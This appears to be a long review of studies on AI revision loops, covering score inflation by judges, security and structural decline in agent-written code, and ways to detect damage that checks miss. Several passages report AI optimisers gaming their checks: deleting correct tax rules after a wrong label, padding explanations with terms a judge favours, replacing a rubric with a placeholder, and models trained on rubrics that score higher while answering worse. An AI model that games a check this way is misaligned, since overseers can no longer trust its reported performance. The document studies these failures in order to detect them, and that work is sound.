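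Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt (2024) looked for a side effect of this kind. According to Pan and colleagues' description of that study, a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. This happened because the criterion covered engagement but not toxicity. A more accurate judge would have helped with the essays, but the tweets needed a second requirement. The tweet study used simulated people, so it does not show how real readers would have responded.

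### Newer models in the same roles

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 and new human ratings. The nearest equivalent is *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), a study of scientific papers. Over ten rounds, one model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences. As a baseline, it also reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

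| Condition | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Any edit that might help, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

More than a quarter of the scores rose without any change to the paper, so the effect of editing has to be measured against that baseline. Cosmetic editing had a real but small effect. The effect was stronger for papers that the conferences had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell. Allowing the model to fabricate did not raise scores more than cosmetic editing did. The model mostly added to the description of methods instead of inventing results, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have introduced contradictions that lowered the scores in the next review.

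The reviewer read only the current version of the paper, like the offline judge in the essay study, which may partly explain why the scores rose so little. No person rated the edited papers, so it is unknown whether the higher-scoring ones were better. Testing this would require several human reviewers per paper, because human reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.26.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) included a human check in a similar loop. For 22 papers, the researchers compared the original with the revision to see whether the changes addressed the reviewer's complaints, and the results were consistent with the higher scores. This confirms that the revisions addressed the complaints, but not that the papers improved as a whole. The researchers also found a consistent bias in the reviewing models. Most of the human-written papers that still had low scores after six rounds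 were about limitations or risks, although human reviewers had given these papers average scores of 4.5 to 6.5 and a leading conference had accepted several. An author revising for such a judge would have a reason to play down negative findings.

Feedback from a model can also produce improvements that people recognise. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a model revised its summaries based on its own evaluations, and human readers preferred the revised versions 89% of the time. Drafts with invented facts or serious omissions improved the most, while drafts that were already good had little room to improve. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one revision guided by a judge raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. A separate model did the scoring, so a shared dialogue is unlikely to have inflated the scores.

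A judge can check a summary against its source text, but without a reference it may reward answers for sounding plausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied this weakness in models trained against such a judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's, its rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This remedy suits questions with one right answer, so it does not suit tasks such as judging an application essay.

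### How a wrong label removed the tax rules

Some loops revise an agent's instructions instead of a finished text, so a bad edit affects every case the agent handles afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly for contract review. The agent examines a set of contracts, a judge compares its findings with stored labels, and another model, the optimiser, rewrites the agent's instructions to raise the pass rate.

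A program had converted the human reviewers' labels into their stored form by looking for a particular string in each record. Where the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, and the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the report as a fault and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the agent's measured performance but made it worse at its job.

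This is verifier error, because the task was to find violations and the label was wrong about whether there was one. A more capable judge would have made the same mistake, since it would have applied the same label. As with the faulty assertion about the adder in *FormalFixer*, the only way to pass was to break something correct. Testing the new instructions on more contracts would not have revealed the loss if the same program had labelled those contracts.

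The optimiser could also exploit the judge when the labels were right. In another of Wahi's loops, the judge checked whether the agent's reasoning matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser instructed the agent to open every explanation with a stock passage full of terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

An early prototype revised a judge's own instructions to bring its scores for code closer to those of human experts. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained scores, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The constant 3 happened to be closer to the experts' scores, with an average error of 0.92 points compared with the original judge's 0.96. The loop therefore selected the placeholder rubric as its best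 version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

These are case reports from one engineer's systems. The test sets held between 9 and 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. Wahi does not estimate how often a loop deletes correct rules, and the tax case has no comparison run with the label corrected. *COBALT* (2026) tested a similar problem in programming under controlled conditions. Models received incorrect test cases that they could not edit and had to defend correct programs against them, and even the latest models remained sensitive to the false feedback.

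### Documents that decline without a score

Laban and colleagues measured how much a text loses when models edit it with no judge to satisfy. The models made pairs of edits that should cancel out. Since each pair, or *round trip*, should return the original document, the researchers did not need a reference answer for either edit. They chained ten round trips into a relay of 20 edits, with a new session for each edit.

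A model could score well by ignoring both instructions and returning the document intact, so the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits. They wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot.

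The table gives the average percentage of the original content preserved and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
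| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

For the three best models, editing alone therefore lowered scores by 19 to 29 points over 20 edits, an average of about 1 to 1.5 points per edit. But many round trips left the document almost unchanged, and about 80% of the total loss came from the few that lost ten points or more, so a developer who inspects only two or three rounds of a loop can easily miss a damaging one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a word count might reveal, whereas the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors.

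The size of the loss depends on the document's length, the files that accompany it and the number of edits. With GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens lost 9 points over 20 edits, and documents of 10,000 tokens lost 40. Removing the irrelevant files that accompanied each document cut GPT-5.4's average loss from 28.5 points to 22.2. Giving the model tools for reading and writing files and running code slightly increased the loss. After 100 edits, the loss had reached 41 points and was still growing, although more slowly.

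Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It puts the average loss for Python at under 1% and notes that working products can reduce the damage with verification loops and other measures. The benchmark's edits were also more drastic than most repairs because they restructured whole documents.

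A model soon stops revising a text if it is allowed to leave it unchanged. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 improve 50 abstracts of scientific papers ten times in a row, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. The first revision changed about 6% of the text. With random sampling turned off, every abstract stopped changing, after 2.6 rounds on average. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts, preferred the final version every time and found no loss of meaning.

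A perfect fidelity score from one model, as in that last finding, does not rule out small errors. When Laban and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether two documents had the same content, its ratings accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in their own measure. Still, the contrast between the two studies suggests that the damage depends more on how much text each round rewrites than on the number of rounds.

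Reconsidering a judgement can make it worse too, even when there is no score to raise. On a subjective rating task in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, every model did worse on its second pass, by 5.1% to 29.2%, while human annotators improved by 17.8%.

### Separating the criterion from the rewriting

In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) tested how a judge's feedback affects revisions of patent applications. GPT-5.6 revised drafts for nine inventions over several rounds. In one condition, it received a judge's report with scores and criticisms. In the other, a control for damage that revision alone might cause, it received the same request to improve the draft but no report. The judge scored both sets from 1 to 10.

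| Reasoning setting | First draft | Revised without the report | Revised with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

With the Instant setting, revision without the report raised the score by 0.90 points, about 70% of the 1.28 points gained with it. With Extra-High, the share was about half. A developer who saw only the revisions made with the report would have given the feedback too much credit. The differences, 0.38 points for Instant and 0.45 for Extra-High, are the best available estimates of what the judge's feedback added, but they are measured on the judge's own scale.

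A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts from the project. The judge's overall scores were 1.85 points higher than the attorney's on average, but the two ranked the drafts in broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. That low correlation may mean little, because the two scores for claims differed by only 0.32 points on average, which suggests that the drafts were hard to tell apart. Koike-Akino and colleagues do not report the attorney's scores before and after revision, so their experiment isolates the effect of feedback on the judge's score but not on the patent.

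The essay study, by contrast, has human grades for every round but no condition in which GPT-3.5 rewrote the essays five times without a judge. The judge's inflated scores can be attributed to the dialogue because the offline judge provides a control. There is no such control for the late fall in the human scores, so it might have come from repeated rewriting, which could flatten the writer's voice even without a judge's feedback. Subtracting the document study's results would not isolate the effect of the feedback, because that study measures how much content survives, while the essay graders judged how good the writing was.

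The same ambiguity affects research reports. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) measured how often AI research agents, when revising a report in response to feedback, broke rubric items that the first version had met. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30 broken items and agreed with the judging model at least 95% of the time, so the losses were real. But the break rate alone does not show whether the feedback drew the agents' effort away from those items or the agents just lost them while rewriting.

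Even without a control, the content that was lost can suggest the cause. Accidental damage would be unlikely to remove exactly the rules that produced a supposed false alarm. In the tax case, the optimiser had also labelled the agent's correct warning as the failure to fix before it deleted the rules behind that warning. This is stronger evidence that the faulty label led to the deletion than a falling average would be, but it covers only one incident.

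## Code revised until it passes

Software engineers built repair loops for code before language models could write it. In *automated program repair*, a tool starts with a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. The tool generates many candidate edits, runs the tests on each edited program, and accepts an edit that makes them all pass. It has no other information about what the program should do, so the edits it accepts show what can pass a test suite when nothing else guides the repair.

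*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches that three such tools had accepted. The overwhelming majority were wrong and had the same effect as a single edit that deleted functionality. Removing a feature that crashes on some input stops the crash, and the tests still pass unless one of them needs that feature. The second repair of the withdrawal function was a patch of this kind.

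To show how easy the tests were to pass, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. Kali produced at least as many patches that passed the tests as each of the three earlier tools, and more that were correct. Some of its patches were correct because deletion is occasionally the right repair. But if a tool that cannot write any code passes as often as tools that can, passing is poor evidence that a tool has fixed the bug.

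Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015), used a second set of tests that the repair tool never ran. A patch that passes the first set and fails the second has *overfitted*, a term from machine learning for a model that fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Withheld tests take less work than having an expert read every patch, but they cannot detect the loss of anything that neither set tests.

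A language model can usually infer roughly what a validation line is for from the code, so the 2015 failure rates don't apply to current repairers. But the selection step is the same, so a loop that stops at the first passing version will still accept a deletion if the tests still pass.

### Ten rounds on secure code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tracked how the security of code changed as an AI repeatedly revised it. They started with ten C and Java programs that do security-critical jobs, such as validating login tokens or building database queries. Expert reviewers and several static analysers had found no vulnerabilities in these programs. GPT-4o revised each one ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 40 chains and 400 revised programs. The prompts gave a direction for the revisions but no check to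 pass, so every chain ran for the full ten rounds.

After each round, the researchers searched the new version with static analysers and by hand, and graded each vulnerability by severity.

| Prompt asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities | Critical ones | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30.4%) |
| More efficiency | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (42.7%) |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 | Input validation (29.8%) |
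| More security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21.1%) |

The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Across 400 programs, these averages add up to roughly 1,850 vulnerabilities, while the table's total is 387. The averages must therefore count a surviving vulnerability again in every round, which means they measure how many flaws a program contains at a given point, not how many a round adds. They rise by 2.6 from the first rounds to the middle ones and by only 1.5 from the middle rounds to the last, which is evidence against Shukla and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerabilities accumulate faster in later rounds.

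Longer code has more places for a flaw, so some of the rise would occur even if the model wrote every line as safely as before. Shukla and colleagues do not give a rate per line, but they report that a 10% increase in complexity (the number of paths through the code) came with 14.3% more vulnerabilities (95% confidence interval 10.7% to 17.9%). If growth alone were responsible, vulnerabilities would be expected to rise by about 10% too. The number of revision rounds also predicted vulnerabilities after the researchers accounted for complexity, although with less than half the weight. So growth probably explains much of the rise but not all of it. These results are less certain than the statistics suggest, because the researchers treated the ten versions in a chain as separate observations.

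The general prompt, "make this code better", names no property to pursue, so it can serve as a rough control for damage from revision alone. It led to about half as many vulnerabilities as the efficiency prompt. The difference was larger for memory safety, where the percentages work out to about 53 flaws under the efficiency prompt and 13 under the general one. In one chain, the model was optimising a memory-allocation function and removed its bounds checks in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory manager, which used memory that the program had already released. Bounds checks take time to run, so speed and safety compete here, as the theorems on omitted attributes require. The feature prompt fits that account less well, because many of its flaws were in new functions.

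Asking for security helped but did not prevent new flaws. Under the security prompts, 27% of rounds brought a net improvement, mostly in the first three rounds. The model added input validation and null checks, but later offset these gains with subtler mistakes, such as replacing a standard cryptographic library with its own code. However, the programs started with no known vulnerabilities, so the model had almost nothing to repair but could still introduce many flaws. When an artifact is already valid, the break-even formula predicts that any repairer with a damage rate above zero will make it worse on average. The same prompts might well have improved a set of insecure programs.

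Shukla and colleagues advise at most three rounds between human reviews. That limit would reduce the risk, but the average program already had two vulnerabilities in the first rounds. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Kadam's finding that security rises with general capability suggests that current models would weaken security less. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) addresses the same problem by limiting what a revision may change.

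### Programs that grow by accretion

Structure is harder to measure than security, because programmers disagree about what good structure is. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, define two measures that a program can compute. The first, *structural erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

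Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of all functions' mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10.

In a program with four functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 5, each function has a mass of 5 × √16 = 20, and erosion is zero. Suppose a new feature needs six more branches. If the agent adds them all to one existing function, that function grows to 25 lines and a complexity of 11. Its mass becomes 11 × √25 = 55, and erosion rises to 55 ÷ 115, or 48%. If the agent instead puts the branches in a new nine-line function, no function exceeds a complexity of 10 and erosion stays at zero. The cutoff makes erosion change abruptly in small programs, but the measure does capture the habit of repeatedly adding branches to the same function.

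The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One such pattern is a hand-written loop that does the work of a built-in function.

The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, a fresh session of the same agent receives a new specification and must extend the existing program. The agents never see the tests. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files. The second checkpoint adds two languages and the fifth adds three more, so a design that treats Python as a special case becomes hard to extend.

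Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never wrote a helper function.

Human projects get worse too. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to the histories of 473 open-source Python repositories, and erosion rose in 53% of them. The agents' 77% is clearly worse, but 53% is the fair baseline. The agents' code was also twice as eroded on average (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose. The verbosity comparison is biased against the agents, because the researchers based some of their patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Erosion also grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code,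 but the steps are not equivalent, because a checkpoint can add a large part of a young program, whereas a commit to a mature repository changes a small fraction of it.

Instructions to avoid wasteful code made the programs cleaner from the start. With GPT-5.5, they cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. In most cases, quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same pace as without them. The share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between tidiness and correctness, because the difference is 11 checkpoints and GPT-5.3 Codex had no such loss.

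These runs are not strictly repair loops. The specification changed at every step, and the agents saw no test results, so trying to pass a check cannot have caused the decline. The programs had to grow, and the agents extended them in the quickest way. A repair loop has a fixed specification, so there is less new code to put in the wrong place. But an error message points to one spot in the code, and adding a branch there is often the quickest way to get rid of the message. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

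Newer models have improved more on one measure than on the other. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives results for several of them. The human figures in the first row come from Orlanski and colleagues.

| Code written by | Checkpoints passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
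| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human repository, but its erosion is still well above the human figure. With more computation, both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote structurally cleaner code, but their pass rates hardly changed. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to structure. Snorkel AI now lists 205 patterns instead of 137, so the verbosity scores of old and new models may not be strictly comparable. The scores are averages over all checkpoints, so they do not show whether the newer models' programs still get worse as they grow.

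Generalising about "agent code" is also risky. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code changes by five coding agents and by people, and found differences among the agents on every structural measure. Claude Code's changes had the deepest nesting. At least half of the changes by Codex, by Devin and by people had no comments, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code typically commented their code.

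### Does the next agent pay for it?

Untidy structure matters mainly because somebody has to work on the code later. Two studies in 2026 measured the effect on that work directly by giving agents the same task on code written by agents and on code written by people.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started from benchmarks of real software issues. For each issue, they removed the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed every test that the human version passed and did not fix the issue. An agent then tried to resolve the issue once in the human code and once in the rewritten code.

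Agents did worse when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of professional codebases, and the unweighted average across all 16 was a drop of about 4 points. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the successful attempt started from human code 64% of the time.

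Patel and colleagues compared the complexity and length of the inherited versions, but none of these usual measures of maintainability predicted the outcome. The intervals are wide, so a moderate effect of structure remains possible. Differences in behaviour were a better predictor. When the agent's version handled invalid input or errors differently from the human one, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human's raised an error, on an input that no existing test covered. The withdrawal function lost the same kind of property. However, the researchers could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such a change.

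*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, the study with the CronTab case, used longer sequences. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python repositories. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third tasks twice, once from the code the developers had left after the earlier tasks and once from the agent's own earlier work. The agents could not see the tests during any task.

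Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own work. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the later gap. That gap grew to 14.0 points when agents also had to pass all the tests from earlier tasks. The table uses this stricter standard.

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference |
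|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests and has not already solved the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Part of the gap in the second row is automatic, because a program that starts with a failing test counts as a failure until somebody repairs it. But agents also solved the new task 7.6 points less often in these cases. One agent had to let a library read text from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. For the next task, the same agent found its own faulty code, copied the method into another function, and failed again. It solved that second task when it started from the developers' version.

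In the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points. So when the inherited code had passed its earlier tests, the study detected no difference between starting from the agents' own code and starting from the developers' code. Measures of size and complexity did not predict when an agent's earlier change would hinder the next task, though the study had only 36 such cases.

The two studies seem to conflict, because Patel and colleagues also kept only code that passed existing tests and still found a drop. The conflict is smaller on the new task alone, where SWE-Maintain's interval for the passing group runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points. Its lower end is close to the average drop of about 4 points that Patel and colleagues found. The designs also differ. Patel and colleagues always had the second agent work on functions the first had rewritten, whereas 55 of SWE-Maintain's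 200 later tasks did not depend on the earlier ones. SWE-Maintain also used newer models and mostly small repositories, with a median of 1,744 lines. Models may have seen popular projects and their fixes during training, which would help them most on the original human code.

Both results count against the claim that untidy structure is the main harm. The harms that these studies could identify came from the code's behaviour, either tests that already failed or a change in how the code treats bad input. Neither study found that complexity or length made the next task harder. One SWE-Maintain result does favour simple code. In cases where the developers' version had led to failure, agents succeeded more often if their own earlier change was simpler than the developers'. The evidence covers only one or two further tasks, and only agents as the maintainers. A person may find a 240-line function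 much harder to work with than an agent does.

The group that passed the earlier tests is the relevant one for repair loops, because a loop that includes those tests in its check does not stop while they fail. However, SWE-Maintain's agents never saw the tests, so their passes were good evidence that the code worked. An agent that revises against visible tests can pass by fitting its code to them, as happened in *AgentSWE*. It is an open question whether such code is as good to build on as code that passed unseen tests.

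### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Maintainers of open-source projects judge more than how the code behaves when they decide whether to merge a pull request (a proposed change). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of real issues. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. According to a summary of that work, *METR Research Update*, the faults were in test coverage, formatting and general code quality.

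The later comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and better controlled. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues with automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

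METR therefore expressed the models' results as a share of that human baseline. On this scale, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. The tests rarely rejected good work, since maintainers would have merged a change on only one of the 27 issues where a model's change had failed the tests.

Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the change did not really solve the issue, it broke other code, or it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. More tests could catch the first two problems. The reasons also varied by model. Many attempts that failed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed with Claude Opus 4 but had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality.

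How capable a model appears depends heavily on the standard for success. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post on METR's data, notes that the length of task a model completes half the time drops from 50 minutes to 8 when the change must be mergeable.

METR judged finished changes rather than successive versions, so it measured the quality problems that remain in code that passes its tests, not whether revision makes code worse. The models also had one attempt each and no review comments, while human contributors can usually respond to a reviewer. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

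More recent evidence comes from benchmarks rather than maintainers' decisions. Senior SWE-bench, a test of senior-level engineering tasks, has a "tasteful solve rate" that credits both correctness and good judgement. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks tastefully, a rate of 34.7%. Only 13 tasks were solved tastefully by all three models, while 55 were solved tastefully by at least one. A developer who could recognise tasteful solutions would therefore get many more of them by choosing among the models' outputs, but could not make that choice with a test suite alone.

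Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), however, suggests that the best models can produce good structure when that is the task. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 for redesigning the live collaboration system of a real product, compared with 89 and 96 for two senior engineers and 63 for Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark uses a single codebase, and its task is a thorough redesign, whereas the task in a repair loop is to make the next test pass.

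### Would more tests be enough?

One view is that the remedy is simply more testing. SWE-Maintain's results support this, since most of the measured harm to later maintenance came from tests that already failed. The study advises developers to keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change by an agent. Rerunning old tests takes almost no effort, so this is good advice in any case. The study also says that developers do not need to review agents' code for style to protect later maintenance. The changes in error handling that Patel and colleagues found can also be tested, since a test of how a function handles bad input takes only a few lines.

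Some of a maintainer's other standards can also become automatic checks. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures the size of a change and whether it stays within the files it should touch. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken program, because tests that pass there do not test the repair. On FrontierCode's easier tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 met the full standard 51.8% of the time.

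Somebody still has to know which property to test, as with the withdrawal function. Formal proofs have the same limitation, and the loop may also weaken the specification. Some measures of structure are easy to compute, but neither Patel and colleagues nor SWE-Maintain found that they predict trouble, and a loop told to lower erosion could do so by cutting a long function into arbitrary pieces. Human judgement is a better guide, but it is expensive and inconsistent; the maintainers turned down about a third of the human changes that their projects had merged.

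Another approach, used in *SWE-CI* (2026), is to define maintainability as whether the code still works correctly after future modifications. A test suite can then score what would otherwise be a matter of taste. This works in a benchmark because the researchers already have the project's later history, which a developer in the middle of a repair loop doesn't have. In SWE-Maintain, the clearest sign that an earlier change would help with the next task was that it had already touched the functions the next task needed, and nobody can check that before the next task exists.

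In the CronTab case, too, no test could have run the code that later failed, because that code was not yet in the project when the agent made its narrow fix. A reviewer could still have asked for a fix that covered the whole module, as the developer's fix did. In cases like this, more tests cannot replace a reviewer who knows how the project is expected to develop.

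## Detecting decline that the check cannot see

Running the same check again cannot show whether a loop has damaged something the check leaves out. Detecting that damage requires something the loop did not have: new test cases for the same criterion, a measurement of a property outside the criterion, or a different judge.

Suppose a repairer had made the withdrawal function pass its text test by adding a special rule for the text "25". One new case, withdrawing "40" from 100, would fail and reveal the problem. More cases of this kind would not reveal the problem in the version that deleted the validation, because that version handles every sensible withdrawal correctly, whether the amount is a number or text. Detecting the missing validation requires a test of a new property, such as refusing negative amounts, or a reader working without a checklist.

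| What the detector adds | What it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same criterion | Code fitted to the visible tests, and damage to behaviour that the criterion covers | Every omitted property |
| A property outside the criterion | Any loss of that property | Every other omitted property |
| A more accurate judge with the original criterion | Verifier error, and a criterion that the loop rewrote | Every omitted property |
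| A judge who does not see the criterion | Losses of properties that nobody listed | Whatever that judge overlooks or does not value |

### Criteria kept out of the loop

A developer can give the loop some of the requirements and keep the rest for measurement. The clearest result from this method comes from model training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained small models to answer medical questions and rewarded them for the weighted share of rubric items they met. They then scored the answers on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* used the benchmark's rubric for each question, which resembles the rubrics used in training. *Appropriateness* used criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

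For the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judging model gave both scores, so they diverged because it checked different things for each. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a repeat training run with regular measurements, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so scoring the held-out criteria during training would have revealed the decline early.

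The researchers also had two models compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, both favored the untrained model's answers, choosing them in 66% and 94% of the comparisons they decided consistently. In science, one chose them in 1% of such comparisons and the other in 90%. Without a rubric, a judge's decisions depend on its own preferences, so a single judge can miss a decline or report one that other judges would not find. A panel of several models, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, at least reveals such disagreements.

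Held-out criteria show that something got worse but not why. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar reversal on what their rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the judge combined them. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, appropriateness ended at 36.7 instead of 26.0. Part of the loss therefore came from adding up separate items, which lets several easy ones make up for a missed essential one. But most of the loss remained, since the untrained model scored 54.1.

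A developer can also look for blind spots before the loop runs by deliberately damaging good work and seeing how the score changes. The same researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the training reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, so training on this reward gave a model almost no incentive to keep the advice.

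The equivalent for code is to take a version that passes every test, delete one statement at a time, and rerun the tests. If they still pass, a repairer could remove that statement without failing a test. In the careful version of the withdrawal function, which converts the text and keeps the rest of the validation, deleting the validation changes none of the four test results. This method can find code that the tests do not protect before anyone has named the property that the code maintains. It will also flag logging and other statements that the tests do not need to cover, so someone has to review the results.

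### Counting breakages as well as fixes

A net gain can hide a lot of damage. Suppose a developer grades 100 cases before and after a round of repair:

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. A repairer that fixed 3 cases and broke none would produce the same gain, but this one broke 6 of the 70 cases that had been right, a damage rate of 8.6%. A gate that blocked those 6 breakages without blocking any fixes would raise accuracy to 79%.

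Vaccarino and colleagues counted both the cases that repair fixed and the cases it broke in their study of formal specifications. On one set of logic problems, self-review by Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.7% of all cases and broke 5.7%, while their system DRAGO fixed 13.2% and broke about 1%. Nearly all of DRAGO's advantage came from breaking fewer cases, which net accuracy alone would not show. In planning, self-review fixed more cases than DRAGO, 159 against 104, but it broke 254 and DRAGO broke 12.

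The counts also help to separate a real change from chance. McNemar's test, which Vaccarino and colleagues used, uses only the cases that changed to test whether fixes and breakages are equally likely. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would occur about 61% of the time, so the three-point gain is no evidence of improvement. With 90 fixes and 60 breakages in 1,000 cases, the gain would still be three points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

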